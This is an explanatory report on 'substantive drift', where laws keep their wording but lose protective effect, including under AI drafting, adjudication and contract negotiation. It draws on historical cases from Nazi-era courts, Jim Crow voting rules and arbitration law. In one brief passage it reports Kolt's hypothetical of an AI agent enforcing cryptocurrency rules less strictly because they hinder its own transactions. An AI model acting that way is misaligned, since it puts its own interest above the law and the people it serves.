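# How Law Could Keep Its Form and Stop Protecting Humans Under AI Administration

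## What it means for law to keep its form and lose its substance

A statute affects people through the officials, judges, lawyers and landlords who work out what it requires in each case. AI systems have begun to do part of this work. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) mentions a Brazilian city that used AI to draft legislation in 2023, a plan to do the same nationally in the United Arab Emirates, and American federal judges who have used AI output in researching and drafting opinions. In this report, "AI administration" means AI systems drafting, interpreting, applying or enforcing law, whether or not a human signs the result.

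Some writers worry that legal protection could fade under AI administration without anyone repealing a law. Legal form is the text, offices, procedures and titles by which people officially identify a legal order. Legal substance is what people can in fact obtain, keep or prevent by relying on the law. For a tenant's right to a heated flat, the form includes a section of the housing code and a court with jurisdiction, and the substance is whether the tenant's complaint gets the radiator working in January. Substantive drift is a lasting change in legal substance that no authorised body has decided on, while the form stays the same.

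### Law in books and law in action

The gap between law's form and its substance is much older than computers. Roscoe Pound, later dean of Harvard Law School, gave lawyers their standard phrase for it in "Law in Books and Law in Action" (1910; available in French in Decoux, *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*, 2016). Pound starts with Tom Sawyer and Huck Finn tunnelling under a cabin to free Jim. They dig with knives because Tom has read that prisoners always do. Around midnight, with blistered hands and hardly any tunnel, Tom throws his knife away and asks Huck for a knife. Huck works out what he means and hands him a pickaxe. Pound thought lawyers had done the same for centuries, keeping old names for new practices. One old legal action covered only goods that the owner had lost and someone else had found. Courts kept this requirement in name but stretched the facts to meet it,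 so one nineteenth-century American case describes a plaintiff carelessly mislaying a hundred wagonloads of freight.

Pound's examples from 1910 include the interrogation of suspects. According to the textbooks, nobody could interrogate a suspect before trial. In practice, the "third degree", meaning harsh and sometimes brutal questioning, had become everyday police work. Rich suspects with lawyers got the protection the textbooks described, but poor suspects did not. In divorce, practice was more lenient than the rules. The rules forbade couples to collude and defined cruelty strictly, so couples settled the property between themselves, one accused the other of cruelty, and the court went through the formalities and granted the divorce. Poor suspects had lost a protection and unhappy spouses had gained a freedom without any legislature amending the law.

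### Why a rule needs someone to apply it

Better drafting would not close such gaps. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in a 1958 lecture, which Harvard's *legal theory* page quotes. He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it is less clear whether it also keeps out bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles, or airplanes. A general word has a "core of settled meaning", surrounded by cases that reasonable people can argue about.

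Hart later called this feature open texture. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's book *The Concept of Law* (1961), traces it to two human limits. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not settled what they want in the cases they fail to foresee. Someone who bans cars to keep a park quiet has never weighed the quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Whoever first has to decide whether the ban covers the toy car must make that choice. Rules of interpretation narrow the choice, but they too consist of general words that somebody has to interpret.

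Hart's opponent Lon Fuller went further, holding that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. As Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller's counterexample was an army truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hardly what the rule is meant to exclude. If Hart is right, the plain cases give a fixed point from which to measure how far practice has drifted. But on Fuller's view, even those cases depend on a sense of purpose that the people applying the rule happen to share, so a change in who applies it could change how they are decided.

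Lawmakers often leave the choice open deliberately, requiring "reasonable" care or a "fair" rate because they cannot list every case. Pound, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Law* (1922), observed that such standards call for a moral judgment on conduct, and for common sense or trained intuition more than exact legal knowledge. American courts had tried to replace reasonable care with fixed rules, such as a duty to stop, look and listen before crossing a railway. These attempts failed, and many states left negligence questions to juries. Pound concluded that fitting the law to the individual case matters no less than the content of the rules. The old law of employment was harsh on workers, but juries could find the facts in whatever way led to a bearable verdict. Pound thought this power alone had probably made that law tolerable. Much of workers' protection therefore came from juries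 rather than from the doctrine.

An official's judgment is in this sense part of what a rule provides, but that judgment may be bad. Pound also wrote that emotional appeals and prejudice swayed juries, and that leaving their discretion unchecked was worse than the mechanical justice it replaced. Police who used the third degree were exercising discretion too. Replacing the human who applies a rule may therefore remove a protection, an abuse, or both.

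Rules keep their open texture when an AI system applies them. In a doubtful case, the system has to settle on a reading, just as a judge does. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a paper on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), discusses Judge Kevin Newsom, who used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It argues that the answer looks like a fact about English but selects one contestable reading and drops the other readings in dispute. Supporters of the practice reply that a model may track majority usage better than a judge who can pick a favorable dictionary definition. Both could be right, because a reading can be closer to common usage and still leave the losing side with less chance to argue for another one.

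### The worry as its authors state it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the broadest version of the argument. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thinking, which limits how far they can stray from what people will accept. In government, for example, officials can use discretion in applying the letter of the law, and police and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does the labour and thinking, these systems will no longer need people, and people will be less able to steer them. This can happen without anyone intending it, as each office automates because AI is cheaper or better.

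They expect AI to take a growing part in drafting and interpreting legislation, and perhaps in judging cases. People would then take less part in the legal system, which might become "increasingly alien" to them. In the milder scenario, democratic procedures persist and politicians formally decide, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. In the extreme scenario, AI systems write rules to suit machines, and citizens need AI help to navigate them.

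That is close to substantive drift, but not the same. Kulveit and colleagues give law only a few paragraphs, and their introduction lists it among the domains for which one could make "analogous arguments". More importantly, the alien legal system they describe comes largely from new, very complex rules, and new rules are a change of form. Suppose instead that an old, short statute stays on the books, anyone can read it, and tenants who rely on it win half as often as they used to. Their paper gives a reason this might happen, which is that humans no longer apply the law, but it doesn't trace the process.

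Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, describes three roles for AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision) in law, and illustrates the first two with a startup whose founder hands the work to agents. An agent that scrapes websites may breach their terms of service, which in practice makes it a *subject* of law, although no court treats it as a legal person. An agent that buys market data under a contract, and goes to court when the data never arrives, is a *consumer* of law. It would need a human's help, because agents cannot currently sue in their own name. The third role, *producers and enforcers* of law, covers agents that draft statutes, interpret contracts, write judicial opinions, look for tax evasion or issue traffic fines. With more freedom, agents might decide which laws to enforce, and against whom.

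Problems arise when one agent holds several of these roles. Kolt's example is an agent that enforces existing cryptocurrency regulations less strictly because they interfere with its own transactions. Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and others had raised the same circularity in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) and compared it to legal endogeneity, the process by which those regulated by a law come to shape how it is interpreted. Kolt also warns of the opposite danger, "perfect enforcement", in which AI systems detect and punish every minor infraction. Patchy enforcement has always been part of what a petty rule meant to the people living under it, so perfect enforcement could make a statute far harsher without changing its wording.

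These two examples are the closest Kolt comes to drift, but Kolt's conclusion is about legal disempowerment, in which humans lose agency and autonomy in a legal order that AI has transformed. People can lose agency without losing protection, or protection without losing agency. A person might have no say in how the law develops and still collect rent and be secure at home, while another might vote, sue and serve on juries even as each legal remedy gradually protects them less. Kolt leaves legal disempowerment to future research, and also allows that AI could strengthen legal institutions, for instance by making law more consistent.

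### A test for substantive drift

A claim that law has lost its substance is easy to make and hard to check, so it helps to have conditions that a change can fail. There are three:

1. The text stays the same, and so do the offices, procedures and titles that go with it.
2. Outcomes change for the people who rely on the text, and the change lasts.
3. No body with the authority to make the change has decided to make it.

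| Event | Same text? | Lasting change in outcomes? | Authorised decision on the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment: parliament halves the notice that tenants get | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary legal development: the highest court openly adopts a new reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open abolition: the government closes the housing courts by decree | No | Yes | Yes, or the government says so |
| Plain lawbreaking: a landlord bribes a clerk to lose a file | Yes | No | No |
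| Substantive drift | Yes | Yes | No |

The first condition is easy to meet, and meeting it proves little by itself. German constitutional lawyers use the word *Verfassungswandel* for constitutional law that changes while its text stays the same. They have debated it for more than a hundred years, as Kersten and Becker note in *Phänomenologie des Verfassungswandels*. Passchier (2017) likewise describes constitutions that change through legal and non-legal forces without formal amendment. Some of these changes are drift. Others are ordinary development, as when a constitutional court announces a new reading and gives its reasons, so that critics know whom to argue with.

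Hart's remarks on games help with the second condition. The scorer's ruling in a cricket match is final even when it is wrong. A few wrong rulings don't change the game, but if they become frequent and the players accept them, the players are no longer playing cricket, even if their rulebook hasn't changed. Hart called the new game "scorer's discretion". He thought much the same of courts, where a rule binds judges as long as most of them follow it and treat departures as wrong. So the bribed clerk is only a lawbreaker, provided that colleagues would condemn the bribe and the victim has a real chance of putting things right. The third degree, as Pound describes it, was more than lawbreaking because it was routine, it looked legal, and poor suspects could do nothing about it.

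Most of the hard cases depend on the third condition. Suppose a thousand judges each sign an AI-drafted judgment in which "reasonable notice" is a few days shorter than before. Each judge had the authority to decide the case, but none decided that tenants should get less notice, and probably none noticed the change. For the test, an authorised decision requires that someone with the power to make the change considered it. A legislature's silence doesn't count, but a parliament that debates the shift and votes down a correction has made an authorised decision.

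Drift can meet all three conditions without being bad. The collusive divorces Pound described meet them as well as the third degree does, and most people today would call the divorces an improvement. Political scientists classify such changes by how they happen, as policy drift, conversion or layering, and each kind can be good or bad.

### Ana's flat

Ana is an invented owner in an invented country with a land register, a tenancy statute and working courts. She owns one flat and lets it through an AI agent, which advertises it, screens applicants, negotiates the lease, collects the rent and orders repairs. Ana signs what the agent prepares. The agent is not a legal person, so the rights and the debts are hers. At the start she has the following:

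- **From her title:** The register names her as owner. She may live in the flat, let it, sell it, borrow against it, leave it in her will and keep strangers out. The state can take it only under a statute, and has to compensate her.
- **From her lease:** The tenant pays 1,000 a month and must return the flat in good condition. Ana may inspect it at reasonable times and raise the rent once a year to a fair level, and she must keep the place fit to live in. The lease is six pages long and she understands all of it.
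- **From the courts:** If the tenant stops paying, her claim reaches a human judge in about four months and costs her roughly one month's rent. The judge hears both sides and gives reasons that Ana can follow. She can appeal, and if she wins, a bailiff enforces the judgment.

She can also dismiss the agent and hire a human one, since several still work in her town. Much of her protection depends on who interprets the words "reasonable", "fair" and "good condition".

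Ana's tenant relies on the same statute and the same courts, so any loss to her has to be weighed against what the tenant gains. If her claim came to take eight months because judges had begun to examine tenants' defences more closely, her tenant would have gained roughly what she had lost. But if tenants won no more often and got their repairs no sooner despite the delay, both would be worse off than before, even though the six-page statute had not changed.

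## Legal texts that changed effect without amendment before AI

Ana and her flat are invented, but humans have often changed the effect of legal texts without AI and without changing the wording. Karl Renner, a social democrat who later became president of Austria, gave the classic account of how this happened to property law in 1904, published in English as *The Institutions of Private Law and Their Social Functions*.

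### Renner on property

Renner started from a craftsman who owned a house, a workshop and some tools. The law defined ownership as a person's full power over a thing, which described the craftsman's position well enough. In a factory, the owner's things were machines that other people had to use to earn a living. Those people signed employment contracts, which the law treated as bargains between equals but which put them under the owner's orders. Ownership had come to give the owner power over people, although no legislature had redefined it.

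Renner called this a change of function. BINUS University's *Karl Renner in the Age of Digital Disruption* quotes a definition in which a legal institution stays constant through a change of economic system while its functions grow, shrink, change or disappear. The benefits of ownership can also pass to someone other than the owner. In Oklahoma in the 1920s, many Osage people kept valid titles to oil income while court-appointed guardians controlled the money.

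Scholars disagree about whether the rule itself has changed in such cases. Kahn-Freund pointed out in his *Introduction* to Renner's book that Renner reasoned as a legal positivist, someone who holds that the law is what the recognised lawmaker has laid down. A consistent positivist can't admit that a rule's effects alter its content. The British political theorist Harold Laski, quoted by BINUS University, thought such rules were "only apparently unchanged". In his view, people eventually have to interpret them to serve purposes their makers never foresaw, or else overturn them.

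The dispute affects which remedy would work. In Renner's account, the judges read the law correctly, so more careful judges would not have helped the factory workers, who needed new labour law. Where a law's effect changed because judges began reading the same words differently, a court can return to the earlier reading.

### Four kinds of gradual change

In 2005, Jacob Hacker, Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen worked out most of the vocabulary political scientists use for these processes. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen added that the kind of change to expect depends on whether a rule's defenders can block attempts to change it, and on how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing it.

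| Kind of change | What happens to the old rule | Defenders' power to block change | Discretion in applying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace it | Weak | Low |
| Layering | It stays, and new rules grow up beside it | Strong | Low |
| Policy drift | It stays, and its effect changes with circumstances | Strong | High |
| Conversion | It stays, and those who apply it turn it to a new purpose | Weak | High |

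Displacement changes the legal form, so it falls outside substantive drift. The other three leave the old text on the books.

European social democrats have stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions, but could not stop them from adding voluntary private pensions, which the conservatives hope will gradually take over. This is called layering. Policy drift helped Japan's Liberal Democratic Party stay in power. As voters moved to the cities, the party neglected to reallocate parliamentary seats, so rural votes counted for more. The power to block change is of little use against drift, because a rule's defenders have to pass something new to preserve its old effect.

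Conversion exploits ambiguity. In 1982 a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux laws to strengthen trade unions. Employers used unclear passages in them to set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions, and the unions ended up weaker. American courts similarly extended the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 from disputes between merchants to consumer and employment contracts. Conversion can also strengthen a protection. In 1964 Congress made the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak, more or less on purpose. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts read the law broadly, and the United States got one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

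Mahoney and Thelen observe that nobody has to want the eventual result, which can be a by-product of struggles over something else. Some people even damage an institution they depend on. In Kenya, swindlers sold forged land documents to buyers who trusted the new system of land records, and each sale helped to destroy the trust it relied on. Politicians took up similar methods instead of stopping the fraud.

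The table sets out expectations, and the cases offered with it illustrate them more than test them. Real cases also combine more than one kind. Still, the table fits fairly well with the two best-documented examples of a law losing its protective effect.

### German private law after 1933

German judges had very wide discretion after January 1933, and soon nobody was left who could stop them from using it as the new government wished. In Mahoney and Thelen's account, these are the conditions for conversion. *Die unbegrenzte Auslegung* ("Unlimited Interpretation"), by the law professor Bernd Rüthers, is the standard history of what followed in private law (Rüthers, 2022, ninth edition).

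The Nazis despised the German Civil Code, in force since 1900, as liberal and individualistic, yet they left most of its text alone apart from the books on family and inheritance (Anstötz 2023, *Die Anwendung der zivilrechtlichen Generalklauseln (§§ 242, 138 BGB) durch die Rechtsprechung*). They had no time to write a new code. Rüthers argues in *Methodenerfahrungen der Rechtswissenschaft im Nationalsozialismus* that this is normal after an upheaval, because legislators cannot rewrite everything at once and judges and legal scholars do most of the adapting.

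They did much of it through "general clauses", provisions so broad that a judge has to supply the standard. Section 138 of the Code makes any transaction void if it offends "good morals". Section 242 requires debtors to perform as "good faith" demands. In 1888 the drafters wrote that the clause on good morals gave judges a freedom previously unknown in large areas of law. They acknowledged that mistakes were possible but trusted German judges to be conscientious. The supreme court later tied good morals to the sense of decency of all fair and right-thinking people, but each judge still had to decide who those people were.

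In guidelines published in 1933, the legal theorist Carl Schmitt told courts to define good morals and good faith by Nazi principles. The 1939 edition of the standard commentary on the German Civil Code printed section 138, on good morals, unchanged, but explained that the decisive test was now popular feeling based on the National Socialist worldview.

Some courts had acted before the commentary appeared. In July 1933 a man named Günther adopted a man named Manasse, a baptised Protestant and former front-line soldier, to give him a German-sounding name. A Berlin court held in September that the adoption contract offended good morals because it concealed Manasse's "non-Aryan" descent. In August 1935 a court in Königsberg refused to let the banns go ahead for a marriage between a Jew and a non-Jewish German, three weeks before the Nuremberg Laws prohibited such marriages. The court did not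 check the Code's own list of obstacles to marriage.

That November, the Hamburg appeal court heard the case of a Jewish merchant who had bought a mail-order coffee business along with its "Aryan" name. The seller had promised not to compete, and the buyer had obtained an injunction to enforce the promise. The court admitted that no statute covered a Jewish owner's use of such a name, but found the agreement immoral, and therefore void, because customers might buy from a Jew without knowing it.

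The new readings also affected people the regime was not persecuting. In April 1935 the supreme court allowed a company to cut a widow's pension for a second time, though the two sides had settled the amount in 1932. The court reasoned that "purified" views of good faith could require a greater sacrifice from people with high incomes.

Rüthers lists the means the state used to get judges to decide this way: guidelines, official letters to judges, rallies, promotions and the removal of political opponents. Law graduates in training also went to an ideological camp. According to Tauchen, the Nazis wanted to keep a semblance of legality, and reinterpreting old statutes did this better than issuing arbitrary new ones. Judges did not always comply. In January 1940 the Reich Labour Court refused to stretch a 1938 decree to cut the pension of a Jewish former employee, because the lawmaker had not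 ordered it. The court allowed for a few exceptions, but Anstötz, citing Rüthers's book, reports that these increasingly became the rule in the following years.

Anstötz selected striking cases rather than drawing a sample, so the cases show that courts could use the old clauses to apply a new ideology, but not how often they did. Haferkamp (2016), in *On the German History of Method in Civil Law in Five Systems*, warns that academic programmes of interpretation are a poor guide to individual judgments, because judges reached their decisions in many different ways. The openness of the wording did not by itself favour persecution, since after the war, West German lawyers proposed using the same kind of clause to bring constitutional rights into private law.

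The German case meets the first two conditions for substantive drift but only part of the third. No legislature had decided that Jews could not adopt "Aryan" business names, but the government had announced how it wanted the law to change and was pleased when the courts changed it that way. The Königsberg court comes closest to drift because it changed marriage law before anyone with the power to do so had acted.

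### The Fifteenth Amendment

In the American South, by contrast, opponents of a legal protection could not remove its text. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids the federal government and the states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Repealing it would have required the approval of three quarters of the states, so white Southern politicians left it in place and added new voting rules, which local officials had plenty of discretion in applying.

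Violence and fraud were the first means of keeping Black citizens from voting. Federal law might have stopped them, but the Supreme Court weakened it in *United States v. Reese* (1876), a case about Kentucky officials who had refused a Black citizen's vote. The Court held that the Fifteenth Amendment did not give anyone a right to vote, only a right not to be refused on account of race. It struck down parts of the enforcement law because they were not limited to racial discrimination. Congress repealed much of the rest in 1894.

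Meanwhile, the Southern states rewrote their own constitutions, beginning with Mississippi in 1890. Louisiana's 1898 constitution required voters to prove that they could read and write or that they owned property worth $300. It exempted men who had been entitled to vote at the start of 1867, and their sons and grandsons. Black men in Louisiana could not vote then, so this "grandfather clause" let poor and illiterate white men vote without mentioning race. The president of the convention, Ernest Kruttschnitt, told the delegates that they had come to let white men vote and to stop Black men from voting.

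According to C. Vann Woodward's *The Strange Career of Jim Crow* (1955), the number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell 99%, from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. The wording of the Fifteenth Amendment did not change during that time.

Black citizens went to court but lost for a long time. In *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898), a man indicted for murder by an all-white grand jury argued that the state had kept Black men off the voter rolls from which it drew its jurors. The Supreme Court ruled that Mississippi's rules did not discriminate on their face, and that the defendant had shown only that officials could abuse them, not that they had.

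Jackson Giles of Montgomery, Alabama, sued for himself and more than 5,000 others, alleging that the state's whole registration system was a fraud designed to keep Black people from voting. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Giles v. Harris* (1903). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the system was a fraud, a court could not cure it by adding another name to the fraudulent list. And if most white people in Alabama were determined to stop Black people from voting, a court order would achieve little, so Giles should seek relief from the political branches, whose members he could not vote for. Giles then sued for damages, and the Alabama courts ruled that he would lose whether or not the registration rules were valid. If the rules were void, the registrars had no power to register anyone and so had done Giles no harm. If the rules were valid, the registrars had acted as judges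 and were immune. The Supreme Court let that ruling stand in 1904.

Later court victories had little effect for years. The Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's grandfather clause in *Guinn v. United States* (1915). Oklahoma responded by keeping everyone who had voted in 1914 on the rolls and giving most others 12 days to register or permanently lose the vote. This law lasted until *Lane v. Wilson* (1939), when the Court said the Fifteenth Amendment also covered "sophisticated" forms of discrimination. The Court struck down whites-only primaries in 1944.

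Registrars still decided who had passed the tests. One white applicant in Louisiana, asked to interpret the state constitution, wrote "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" and passed. The Supreme Court recorded the answer in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), which upheld the Voting Rights Act of 1965. That law suspended the tests in much of the South and sent federal examiners to register voters. Within roughly two years, Black registration in Louisiana rose from about 32% to about 59% of those eligible.

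The state conventions announced what they were doing, and the Supreme Court had Giles's factual allegations before it. The change still fits the test for substantive drift, because no body with the power to repeal the amendment ever decided to do so. Drift can therefore continue openly for decades if the people who see it can't stop it or don't want to.

### Counting sham constitutions

David Law and Mila Versteeg tried to measure how common it is for constitutional rights to exist mainly on paper in "Sham Constitutions", a 2013 article in the *California Law Review*. They coded which rights each national constitution promised and compared the promises with existing indicators of how governments behaved. As they explained in I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the Problem of Sham Constitutions*, they covered personal integrity rights (such as freedom from torture), civil and political freedoms,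 and socioeconomic and group rights. Countries that promised a great deal and delivered little scored lowest, with Sudan last and Zimbabwe close behind.

A country that promises little cannot do very badly on this measure, however brutal its government. Uganda, whose record on personal integrity rights the authors considered especially bad, wasn't among the worst 25. I-CONnect's *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China* reports that China's constitution was among the 25 worst shams in 1986 but no longer was by 2006. By then it was among the 25 weakest constitutions, which promise little and deliver little.

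The study shows that a wide gap between legal text and practice is common among states and can last. It gives less evidence of drift, because one can't tell from a single year's score whether a right has lost its force or never had any. The scores can also improve without anyone becoming safer, since a government can close the gap by promising less.

Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, argue that a longer list of rights can give governments excuses to ignore the ones they dislike, which can then erode in practice. They explore this with a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, data from many countries between 1946 and 2018, and a case study. If they are right, people can lose protections in practice even as a legal order adds more to its text.

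### The Persons Case

Unchanged words can also come to protect more people. Canada's constitution of 1867 allowed the Governor General to appoint "qualified persons" to the Senate. In the 1920s five women from Alberta, including the magistrate Emily Murphy, pressed the government to ask the courts whether "persons" included women. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in April 1928 that it did not. The women appealed to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for Canadian cases.

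The Privy Council's *Edwards et al. v. Attorney-General for Canada et al* (1929) reversed that answer. The judges found earlier Canadian legislation inconclusive about what Parliament had meant. Older English decisions had excluded women because the common law barred them from public office. Lord Sankey, who wrote the judgment, considered that bar a custom that had outlived its reasons, and he replied "why should it not?" to anyone who asked why the word should include women. JURIST's *Women declared “Persons” in Canada* (2009) quotes his description of the exclusion as "a relic of days more barbarous than ours".

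Sharpe stresses in *The Persons Case and the Living Tree Theory of Constitutional Interpretation* that this departed from a long line of cases. Sankey justified it by comparing the constitution to "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits". His method uncomfortably resembles the Berlin court's four years later. Both courts took a general word from an older text and read it by the values of their own time, and a rule against reading texts this way would have stopped both.

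The Persons Case is nevertheless ordinary legal development, not substantive drift. The highest court answered a question the government had formally put to the courts, gave its reasons, and left legislators free to respond. The excluded group could also appeal to judges outside the Canadian court that had ruled against it, an option Giles did not have.

### What the cases share, and what depended on human motives

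In each of the courtroom cases, a general term or test left room for choice: good morals, good faith, a satisfactory interpretation of the constitution, qualified persons. The outcome depended more on who interpreted the term, and whether anyone could correct them, than on vagueness itself, which helped the Canadian women and ruined the Jewish coffee merchant. German judges after the purges shared an outlook, as did Southern registrars, so a person who lost before one of them could expect to lose before the next. Appeals went to courts that shared the outlook or would not confront it. The victims also had little political power to change the law, in Louisiana because they had lost the vote.

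Human motives drove much of what happened in the German and Southern cases. Registrars and convention delegates wanted to keep white people in power. German judges had careers to protect, and some believed in the cause. An AI system that drafts judgments need not have any of these motives, so these cases give no reason to expect AI administration to persecute a particular group unless the people in charge of it want it to.

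A common outlook is different, because it can arise without malice. The Nazi state needed dismissals, promotions and training camps to give thousands of judges a shared outlook. Courts that all rely on the same AI model would get a similar uniformity just by buying it. Renner's factory and the Japanese electoral map also suggest that a rule's effect can change a great deal without the people applying it intending the change.

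Human motives also led people to slow the damage and eventually repair some of it. The Reich Labour Court resisted in 1940, at least for a while. Giles went back to court after losing, and the five women appealed overseas. An AI system might be more faithful to the text than the Hamburg judges were, but a legal order that relies on it would also need people who notice a loss and have somewhere to challenge it.

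Malice also leaves evidence. Kruttschnitt boasted about the purpose of the Louisiana convention and Schmitt published guidelines, so later judges and historians could show what had happened and why. Proof of purpose can decide a case. In *City of Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), four of the nine Supreme Court justices read the Fifteenth Amendment as forbidding only deliberate discrimination. On that reading, even if an automated registrar wrongly disenfranchised as many voters as Louisiana did, they would have no claim under the amendment if nobody had meant to exclude them because of their race.

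## Contracts drafted and negotiated by AI

Like the German judges and Southern registrars, who held public office, private parties can change what a statute does in practice, and they usually need only a contract. Many statutory rights are defaults, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Others are mandatory, and no contract can remove them.

American sales law is largely a set of defaults. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a merchant who sells a boiler implicitly promises that it will work as boilers ordinarily do, and a buyer whose boiler fails has four years to sue. In most states the seller can drop the promise by selling the boiler "as is", or keep it but cut the time to sue to one year or limit the remedy to repairs. A contract can also choose the court. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a couple from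 Washington State had to bring their injury claim in Florida because the small print on their ticket named the courts there.

Customers rarely know that they are giving up such rights, in theory in return for a lower price. When Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked shoppers on software websites, only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

### The Federal Arbitration Act

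The arbitration clause is the best-known American example of standard terms reshaping statutory rights. It sends disputes to a private decision-maker whose rulings the courts enforce with very little review. In the early twentieth century, courts often refused to enforce a promise to arbitrate future disputes. Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act in 1925 for merchants who wanted these promises to bind. The Act makes a written arbitration clause in a contract involving commerce "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", except on grounds that would undo any contract. After a seamen's union objected, Congress exempted the employment contracts of seamen, railway workers and "any other class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce".

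For decades the Federal Arbitration Act rarely affected consumers or employees. In 1953 the Supreme Court let an investor sue a brokerage firm in court despite an arbitration clause. The Court changed course in the 1980s. *Southland v. Keating* (1984) applied the Act in state courts, where it overrode a California law that guaranteed franchisees the right to sue in court. *Gilmer v. Interstate/Johnson Lane* (1991) sent an age discrimination claim to arbitration. In 1995 Justice Sandra Day O'Connor complained that the Court was building "an edifice of its own creation". In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), five of the nine justices read the Act's exemption for workers as covering only transport workers, so an electronics store salesman had to arbitrate.

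*AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) concerned $30.22 in sales tax that AT&T had charged a couple on phones it advertised as free. Their contract required arbitration and barred customers from joining their claims, though hardly anyone will pursue $30 alone. California's courts treated such bans as unfair in small consumer contracts, but the Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrode the California rule.

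The labour scholar Alexander Colvin estimated that by 2018 mandatory arbitration covered more than half of non-union private-sector employees, about 60 million people. Laws against discrimination and underpayment still formally protected these employees, but they could no longer take most such claims to a judge or jury. Defenders of arbitration reply that it is quicker and cheaper, and that many of these employees would never have found a lawyer to take their cases to court.

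Under the test for substantive drift, the Supreme Court's readings are ordinary legal development because the Court adopted them openly and gave reasons. But the Court decided only that companies may use these clauses, and company lawyers then determined how many people would lose access to a court through the standard forms they wrote. Congress has voted on parts of the result and left most of the rest to whoever writes the forms. In 2017 it overturned a federal rule against class-action bans in consumer finance contracts, and in 2022 it let people who allege sexual harassment or assault choose a court over arbitration.

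### From one agent's draft to everyone's presumed intent

Companies still needed lawyers to write those forms. Suppose AI agents take over that work. A homeowner asks an agent to find a roofer who will charge a low price and finish before winter. The roofer's agent sends a draft that meets both requests but sets a 30-day limit on complaints about bad work. The homeowner's agent accepts because the draft meets both requests, and the homeowner reads a summary that gives the price and the date but not the limit.

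Other roofers' agents propose the same 30-day limit on complaints, because it is common in the contracts they draw on. Kolt expects most legal agents to run on a handful of underlying models, which would make their drafts even more alike. After a few years, 30 days is the market standard. Then a homeowner sues over a leak under a contract that sets no such limit and only requires "prompt" complaints. The judge gives "prompt" its usual meaning in the trade, as contract law has long allowed, and that meaning is now 30 days. The homeowner loses without ever having accepted the limit, even through an agent, although a statute still gives customers several years to sue for bad work.

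The evidence so far covers individual steps in this chain. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey, notes that businesses increasingly use AI agents to review and draft contracts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses an AI system to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. On acceptance, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but rarely used it to get a better deal, and that their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. If this is true of clauses as well as prices, it favours whoever sends the first draft. In consumer contracts, that is nearly always the business.

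A small test in *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2024) illustrates the last link, from custom to presumed intent. It used a 1917 case in which a builder and a foundry may have agreed by telephone on payment "in the usual manner". The builder said that builders usually received 85% of what they were owed every month. Arbel and Hoffman asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 whether the parties had meant monthly payment, first showing them only the letters, then adding the telephone call, and then the custom. The models' estimates shifted with each addition. A human judge would probably have reacted in much the same way. In the roofing example, though, the custom itself may have come from software, without any roofer or customer having preferred it.

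### Bargaining between unequal agents

Much depends on whether the homeowner's agent is as good as the roofer's. Several experiments have measured what happens when one side has the weaker model.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over real products, including cars and real estate. Both agents had the retail price. The buyer's agent also had its user's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. For a baseline, DeepSeek-R1, then a strong model, bargained against itself. Using a weaker model as the buyer raised the price by 1 to 2%, while using one as the seller lowered it by 7 to 14%. The average payment in the baseline deals was $1.4 million, so a 2% increase came to about $30,000. Some weak models also failed to follow their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its user's budget in almost 12%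 of cases. Other buyers' agents revealed a generous budget, and the seller's agent then raised its price to match, sometimes above the list price.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded for a week with no human involved. In the market whose deals counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

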